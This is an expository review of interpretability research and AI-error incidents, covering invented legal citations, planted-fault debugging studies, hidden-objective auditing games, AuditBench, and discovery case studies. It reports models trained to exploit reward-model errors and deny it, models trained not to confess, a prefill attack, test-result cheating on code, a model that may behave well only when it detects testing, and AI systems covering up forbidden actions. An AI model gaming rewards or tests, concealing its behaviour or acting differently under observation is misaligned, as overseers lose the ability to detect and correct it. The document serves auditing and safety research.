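Incident records cover cases in which someone used a wrong output. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

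The lawyer tried to check the case by asking the same system that had produced the error. Searching for it in a legal database would have given him independent evidence within minutes.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it contained more than 500 decisions from many countries. The database shows that *Mata* was not an isolated case and that lawyers kept making the same mistake despite years of publicity. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret, since opponents and judges now look for invented cases.

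Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on the country's welfare compliance system. An academic had noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist, and the report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of a language model and kept the original recommendations. The false references made the report look better supported than it was, though they don't prove that the recommendations were wrong.

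Invented sources probably make up a larger share of known incidents than of all errors in generated text, because they are easy to prove. If a model cites a real judgment but slightly misstates what the court decided, a reader has to find the judgment, read it and understand the law to prove the error. Kim and colleagues' experiment found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. That benefit depends on someone opening the sources, and the people who submitted the work in these cases had not done so.

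## Tests of explanations for debugging models

A developer who searches a model for faults usually can't tell how many she has missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault, so they know what there is to find. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

### Data scientists with doctored data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used census records and models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. They planted several problems that data scientists often encounter. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data, because software sometimes replaces missing values with the average. A model trained on these records learned that income peaks sharply at 38.

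Eleven data scientists explored a model with either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Some noticed odd patterns, such as a peak at 38, but explained them away or assumed they were right because the tool displayed them. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

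The charts were faithful to the model, which did predict higher incomes at age 38. To find the fault, a data scientist also had to know roughly how income should vary with age, and to treat the peak as a sign of bad data rather than a real pattern.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations contain evidence of a fault. They trained image classifiers on photos whose backgrounds indicated the correct label, and heatmaps showed that the classifiers relied on the backgrounds. But heatmaps didn't reliably identify training photos with wrong labels, and some kinds of heatmap hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights in a trained model's upper layers with random numbers.

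They also asked 54 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was good enough to sell, showing them its predictions and heatmaps. Participants relied mostly on whether the predicted breeds were right, and failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps. Checking only the predictions will miss a spurious correlation between breed and background whenever the test photos contain the same correlation as the training photos.

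A developer who already suspects the background can test it directly. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) deals with the harder case, in which she doesn't know what to suspect. The researchers trained some models on images, such as X-rays of hands, in which a small tag, a stripe or a blur always came with one of the answers. They trained others on clean images, and then made three comparisons:

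- **Known mark.** When an image contains the mark, does the faulty model's explanation point to it?
- **Unknown mark.** On ordinary images without the mark, does the faulty model's explanation differ from the clean model's? If it doesn't, a developer who has never heard of the mark has no reason to worry.
- **False alarm.** When an image contains the mark, does the clean model's explanation point to it too?

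The tests covered heatmaps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training images. None was effective when the mark was unknown, especially if it was a blur, which has no location that a heatmap could highlight. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting marks that the clean model didn't rely on.

### Removing what the model should ignore

A developer who finds a spurious correlation still has to repair the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests ways to repair models that first score an image for a list of concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then predict the answer from those scores alone. A developer can read the list and delete a concept.

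In one task, the models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photos that mostly showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the other, they had to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading clue was whether the animal was indoors or outdoors. One kind of model used roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words, and the other used 100 to 200 concepts shown as image patches. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed spurious. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of photos it found hardest, such as waterbirds on land.

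| What happened to the model | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deleted, ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Deleted, targeted retraining | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deleting the concepts helped the patch models slightly and hurt the word models, which had probably relied so much on the background that they had little else to use. After ordinary retraining, the models relied on the background again, but through different concepts. In one example, the original model had relied on "beach", "sea" and "lake", and the retrained one relied on "water" and "bamboo".

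Targeted retraining uses the marked concepts to find training photos that break the pattern. Suppose there are 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, with 90 of each on the usual background. If someone shuffled the labels at random, about 50 photos labelled "waterbird" would show water and 50 would show land. The method weights each photo by how much more common its combination of label and background would become:

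$$\text{waterbird on water: } \frac{50}{90} \approx 0.56 \qquad\qquad \text{waterbird on land: } \frac{50}{10} = 5$$

With these weights, the background no longer predicts the bird. The method also adds the marked backgrounds to some of the typical photos, so a waterbird on water might get a patch of bamboo.

The students had an easier job than most developers because the researchers had warned them in the instructions about shortcuts, such as a model recognizing wolves by the snow behind them, and had deliberately added spurious candidates to the word list. Still, pairs of students who marked the same word model agreed only about half the time. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, did the marking about as well as the students, and its marks led to 58.3% accuracy on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs. The bird results with word concepts also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation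 of 16 points for targeted retraining.

### A hidden objective

Someone debugging a large language model has no short list of concepts to read through. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a large language model and had four teams look for it.

The fault involved reward models. Developers train chatbots partly with scores from these separate models, which imitate human judgments of answers. Marks and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented blog posts, memos and paper abstracts that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

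The model also started to exploit the other five errors, as well as new ones described only in a prompt. It had therefore learned to do whatever its training documents or prompt described as scoring well with reward models, which is more general than 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues call this the model's objective, meaning that its behaviour consistently fits this goal, including in new situations. The same training also taught it not to admit any of this.

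The teams knew only that the model might behave in concerning ways. To win, they had to explain why it ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself and list over 90% of the behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | Access | Found the cause? | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
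| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | Over 70 |

All three winning teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training set. On Team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features the sentence activated. One was a feature for errors in reward models, and the texts that activated it most included the invented documents. Team 2 collected odd behaviours in conversation, listed them in a prompt and found the same kind of feature among the most active.

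Team 3 used a prefill attack, in which they wrote the start of the model's reply and let the model finish it. They began the reply with a supposed private note about what the model should not mention. Across hundreds of completions, the model brought up reward models and an Oxford study of their errors. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when another search, for the names of two fictional people in a training example, led to the documents.

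Team 4 came close when its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy and it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10. But they identified less than 15% of the behaviours, and they couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained the model to have each odd habit. Teams with the training data could see that some of the habits never appeared in it. Team 4 could still have won in principle, since Team 3's attack needed only conversations, and the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who asked about it by name. Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, so their more limited access may not be the only reason they did worse.

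The game is weaker evidence for interpretability tools than Team 1's speed suggests. Team 3 won without them, and Marks and colleagues found that a semantic search, which looks for training texts similar in meaning to a query, could have replaced Team 1's method. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), gives an example where search would fail. Searching with an omelette recipe that strangely includes chocolate would only return more recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they had caused the model to add the chocolate.

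All three successes depended on documents that stated the cause in plain words. A natural fault may have no such documents.

### Automated investigators

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) therefore tested an AI agent on the same game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features, and it won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

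Four runs would be enough for a success rate of 43% if they succeeded independently and the combining agent always recognized a correct answer:

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

With ten such runs, the rate would be 75%. Since Anthropic pooled many runs and got 42%, the agents probably tended to miss the same things, or the combining agent sometimes overlooked a correct answer. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on a model it hasn't been tuned for.

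*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations and in the other half with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. According to an earlier account by Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts before this training, and on about 2% after the stronger form of it.

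The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
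| Having the target write the user's messages, prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's replies, prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the target's internals. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all on the target. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the target had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator learned from this what to test, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model.

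Tools that read or change a target model's internals helped mainly on easy targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. In one of the better cases, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from one to eight out of 16, but two of the helper-model tools raised it to 15.

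### Good evidence, wrong conclusions

Some tools produced accurate evidence of the hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them in isolation, but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons.

In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the target's replies, it often wrote words the target would probably have used anyway.

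Tools also distracted the investigator. With Petri's reports, it tested the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from the reports, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the target's activations that is meant to make its answers more honest. But it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

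Finally, the investigator failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had much the same trouble with the peak at age 38.

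A more capable investigator might do better on all three counts. But the scoring is generous, because a successful run can include nine false accusations. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one. Measuring that would require something like Adebayo and colleagues' false-alarm test, with some models that have no planted behaviour.

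### Planted and natural faults

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, then check that the behaviour appears. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that this training can damage the rest of the model. In 80 small models with planted rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, the quality of ordinary conversation fell to 86% of the original model's, and the models scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

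Wang and colleagues retrained these models with a gentler method that teaches a preference between two answers, and compared how well nine tools recovered the planted rules before and after. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most in accuracy on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to a model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Earlier research had also found that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal the subject of the training, so damage can make a tool look better too.

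The researchers then planted medical biases in 163 versions of another Llama model. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. A language model investigated each version. An internals tool exposed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality (−0.40). These correlations don't prove that realism itself caused the differences, and they give no simple rule for converting a success rate on planted faults into one for natural faults.

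Planted faults can at least be made more realistic. Wang and colleagues mixed the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

In one model, the age bias stayed about as strong when $q$ fell from 1 to 0.8 and became too weak only at 0.6 or below. Over the tested range of $q$, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

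Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, addressed a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. Their model read notes on 1,956 spine surgery patients and predicted who would go home the next day. SHAP scores showed that it relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc", which often recorded a plan that the staff had already made. The researchers hid these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated, matching actual discharge rates more closely. But it identified fewer of the patients who did go home the next day, and it wasn't consistently better at ranking patients by their chance of going home.

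Cho and colleagues hid a word only if it had a high SHAP score and was on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand. They were thus using SHAP to confirm a suspicion, which is the easier of Adebayo and colleagues' two situations. Cho and colleagues also had no ground truth for which words gave away the answer, so they couldn't fully determine whether a note saying that a patient will probably go home tomorrow gave it away or reflected a doctor's sound judgment of the patient's recovery.

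### Investigations at AI companies

AI companies now use interpretability tools on models they release. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model behaved better in safety tests than earlier models but sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. It might therefore have behaved well only because it recognized the tests. Anthropic couldn't settle this by reading the model's written reasoning, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

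Anthropic's researchers looked for internal features that had grown stronger during training and found some related to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing these features made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This is better evidence than a feature's label alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But interfering with a model can also make it misbehave for unrelated reasons, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing other features.

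In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lists this investigation among the influences on his team's plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and chose to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to find out why.

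Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate a model's activations into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, such tools didn't help predict what would change a model's behaviour. They may still be good enough for monitoring, where a false alarm only takes up some of an investigator's time. To establish the cause of an incident, an investigator still has to rerun the model without the suspected cause.

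## Case reports of hypotheses drawn from models

Scientists who examine a model usually want to learn about the thing it predicts, such as a disease or a mathematical object, whereas a developer may only want to know whether her classifier relies on the background of a photo. An explanation can suggest a fact about the disease or object, but confirming it requires evidence from outside the model, such as a proof, an experiment or data from another source.

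### From a prediction to a theorem

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method with Euler's formula, which mathematicians have long known. Suppose a model learns to predict a solid's number of faces from its number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area. Attribution should show that volume and surface area don't matter. A mathematician could then look for a formula using only corners and edges, and find that faces = edges − corners + 2. A cube, for example, has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces.

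Their new result was about knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some of these come from the geometry of the space around the knot, and others, including a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of knots it hadn't seen, compared with 25% by chance, so there was something to find. Then they measured how strongly the network's error $L$ responded to a small change in each input $x_i$, averaged over all the knots in a data set:

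$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Three inputs stood out. They describe a parallelogram made by cutting open and flattening a tube around the knot. One side has length $\lambda$, and the other is a complex number $\mu$, which counts as two inputs. A new network given only these three numbers predicted the signature just as well. This check matters because attribution scores can be misleading, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP. If the scores had identified the wrong inputs, the new network would have done worse.

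The mathematicians then studied plots of the three numbers and combined them into one, which they named the natural slope. It measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

$$\text{slope} = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

A simple linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature $\sigma$. One knot, for instance, has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. The researchers conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never be much larger than the knot's volume, another geometric measurement:

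$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| < c_1\,\text{vol} + c_2$$

This is false, although several large data sets supported it. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. Adding $q$ full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about $-9q$ and twice the signature by about $-8q$, so each twist widens the gap by about one. The volume stays below a fixed limit no matter how many twists are added, so no choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ works for every knot.

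The corrected statement, which the mathematicians proved, adds a quantity called the injectivity radius. This is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop:

$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

Heavy twisting creates such a loop, which makes the right-hand side large enough. The attribution scores had already ranked the injectivity radius among the next most relevant inputs. The radius is rarely very small in ordinary knots, so the mistake hadn't shown up in a census of 1.7 million knots, and the researchers had to build knots specifically to disprove their conjecture.

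Davies and colleagues used the same method on a 40-year-old conjecture in the mathematics of symmetry. Attribution led them to focus on one kind of edge in very large graphs, and from this they found a new way to take the graphs apart and proved a theorem about it. They also made a conjecture that would settle the old one if proved, and found no exception in more than three million graphs. As the knot case shows, such a check is limited evidence without a proof.

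### Lessons from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that human players don't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, $z^+$, with those along worse ones, $z^-$. They searched for a simple pattern $v$ that was at least as strong at every step of the better line:

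$$v \cdot z^+_t \;\ge\; v \cdot z^-_t$$

Each such pattern was a candidate concept. To test whether the concept was useful, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing it, and trained that version on examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both stages.

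Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
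| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

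Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also point out that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The experiment can't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style, because no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, and it learned less from the random positions.

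Unlike the natural slope, the concepts also never became statements that someone could check. The grandmasters saw only examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of a concept have in common. Matching AlphaZero's moves is good evidence of better chess only because AlphaZero is so strong. Checking whether the grandmasters went on to win more games would be a more direct test.

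### Hypotheses from text

Social scientists often want to know which features of a text go with some outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding them, called HypotheSAEs. It converts each text into a list of numbers and uses a sparse autoencoder to break these down into features. A statistical model then picks the features that best predict the outcome. For each of these, a language model compares texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, and describes the difference as a hypothesis in words, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

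The description can be less predictive than the feature, because the language model may describe the feature badly. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without something. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$S(\text{description}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is larger the worse the two match. Suppose the feature and the description each apply to a tenth of the texts, and 90% of the texts with either one also have the other. Then $\delta$ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A feature with a difference of 0.30 guarantees at least 0.19 for its description. If the match is only 70%, $\delta$ is 0.33 and the guarantee is gone. The description therefore needs its own test.

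Movva and colleagues first tested the method on a problem whose answer they knew, as in the tests with planted faults. They marked Wikipedia articles on any of five topics and used the method to generate five hypotheses about what the marked articles had in common. Two of the hypotheses matched a topic exactly, and the others were somewhat too broad or too narrow.

The researchers then generated 20 hypotheses for each of three real data sets: news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Another language model judged which texts in a set-aside portion of the data fitted each hypothesis. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 predicted the outcome in those texts, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. At the threshold used, 60 hypotheses with no predictive value would be expected to produce 0.15 successes. All 15 successful hypotheses about headlines still helped predict the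 outcome after the researchers accounted for the findings of an earlier study of the same data.

A hypothesis can hold up on held-out data and still suggest a wrong conclusion. In speeches from 2005 to 2007, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". This is a procedural formula, and Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so their members handled more of the routine business. The pattern is real, but it probably reflects which party was in charge more than what Republicans believe. Testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress can't reveal this, but testing on speeches from the next Congress, which Democrats controlled, might.

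The headlines allow a stronger conclusion because the website had shown readers different headlines for the same article at random, so a difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways. To find out whether a question puts readers off, someone would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they ask one.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in many of the tests described earlier, such as predicting what would change a model's behaviour. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for than to acting on known ones. The results with text fit this view, provided that the concepts found are then tested separately.

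### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built a model of this DNA called Pleiades and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The interpretability company Goodfire then investigated how the model did this and described the result in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026).

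The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Instead, the nine internal features that contributed most to the classification all tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Others had already studied fragment length for detecting cancer, but not systematically for Alzheimer's.

To test the idea without the large model, they built a simple classifier from measurements of fragment length. They chose 11 of 2,478 measurements using data on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, and tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate group. They did the same with the two kinds of marker that earlier research had proposed.

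| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The simple classifier doesn't run Pleiades, so its result would stand even if Goodfire had misunderstood the model. This is an advantage of using explanations to generate hypotheses. A scientist can get a good idea from an unfaithful explanation and confirm it by other means, whereas a doctor who acts directly on one may harm a patient.

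So far the confirmation is weak. With 25 people, fragment length could be an excellent marker or barely better than guessing, and its interval overlaps widely with those of the older markers. Goodfire also warns that length may predict the disease only because of how the researchers collected the data. For example, the fragments might differ only because patients' blood waited longer in the laboratory than other people's. The second group makes this less likely, because the same difference in handling would have to occur there too. The classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease (0.51), which could mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's or that it is an accident of the original data. Goodfire reported that tests on larger groups were under way.

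### A discovery that wasn't one

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to recognize the disease from chest X-rays, often with impressive results. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined what such models had learned. According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps and artificially altered images to show that the models classified most X-rays using regions outside the lungs.

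Because COVID-19 was new and affects much of the body, someone hoping for a discovery could have hypothesized from the same heatmaps that it left signs outside the lungs that radiologists had overlooked. This hypothesis would have come from an accurate model and a faithful explanation, and it would have predicted very well which new X-rays from the same collection came from COVID-19 patients.

The models had mostly learned to recognize where the images came from. Researchers had often taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and the others from another, with different equipment, labels and ways of positioning patients. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 of patients who had pneumonia before the pandemic. A model trained on data like these can use anything that changed between the two periods,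 instead of signs of the disease, to tell the groups apart. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, where such differences no longer predicted the diagnosis.

Pleiades' reliance on fragment length was as unexpected as the X-ray models' reliance on areas outside the lungs. A scientist can't use an explanation to distinguish a discovery from a shortcut, because it correctly describes the model in both cases. Finding the same pattern in new cases from the same source doesn't help either. She needs cases in which the two possibilities lead to different predictions, such as X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same machine in the same month.

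### Ideas and designs without an explanation

A user who can test an output directly may not need to know how the model arrived at it. One example is a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables that joins a group of towns. For decades, nobody knew whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could find one in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

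In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

Running the algorithm on a million networks would not have been enough to verify it, just as 1.7 million knots weren't enough. The claim covers every possible network, so only a proof can establish it. A proof also explains why the algorithm works, though not why the model produced it. Any expert can check the proof step by step without trusting the model, and simplifying it makes it easier to check.

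In protein design, laboratory tests take the place of a proof. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, a task usually done by specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, the molecules they were meant to attach to. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), a UA.News summary of a *Nature* news report.

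A radiologist would have no use for a model that was wrong 89% of the time unless she could easily tell when. A laboratory can. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of $n$ designs binds is

$$1 - 0.89^{\,n}$$

which reaches 95% with 26 designs. In practice some targets are harder than others, so a laboratory might need far more for one target and fewer for another. Binding is also only a first step, since a protein that sticks to its target may still be useless or harmful as a drug.

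### The cost of a false lead

Testing a lead is worthwhile if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the value of the discovery, is worth more than the time and money the test takes. When the test takes little of either, even a low success rate is good enough. HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and $1.29 to process the congressional speeches, so a researcher loses little if a quarter of its hypotheses fail. This reasoning applies Fok and Weld's argument about verification to research.

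But tests that are easy to run also give wrong results, and these add up when there are many hypotheses. Suppose a method produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A test that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones will pass 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so more than a third of those that pass are false. Repeating the test on these 125 with fresh data leaves 64 true hypotheses and about two false ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers who generate hypotheses in large numbers also use methods designed to test large numbers of them.

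The second test removes so many errors only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A shortcut present in both data sets will pass every time. A good test often takes extra work because researchers have to find data from a different hospital or another Congress. For Alzheimer's disease, they have to recruit new patients, and a false lead could take up years of work and many blood samples. An error does even more harm if people act on it before the second test, for instance by using a COVID-19 model in a hospital because it did well on images from its own collection.

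### Failures that nobody reports

The success stories don't show how often an explanation leads to a discovery. Davies and colleagues describe two areas of mathematics in which their method worked. They say it needs large amounts of data and patterns that a model can learn, but they don't say how many other problems they tried. That number doesn't affect whether the knot theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on the method.

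For findings that rest on statistics, unreported failures also affect how likely a published finding is to be true. If about half of the 25 people in Goodfire's second group had Alzheimer's, a worthless marker would reach an AUROC of 0.78 or more about 1% of the time. If 50 research groups each tried one worthless marker on a group of that size, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one would have a result this good to publish. Nothing suggests that Goodfire selected its result this way, and it did report the poor results for methylation and cell types, but readers can't see failed projects at other companies.

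In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research on explanations by whether it leads to actions with tested benefits. They count the chess study among the well-validated examples, but say such successes are a small fraction of the literature. Even that fraction would overstate the success rate if researchers tend not to publish failed attempts.

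Some of these cases include their failures. Of Movva and colleagues' 60 hypotheses, 15 didn't hold up, Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters got worse on two concepts, and the 11% for proteins is a share of all the designs, including those that didn't bind. But these numbers come from projects that succeeded well enough to publish. To estimate a new project's chance of success, researchers would have to register their attempts before they know the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

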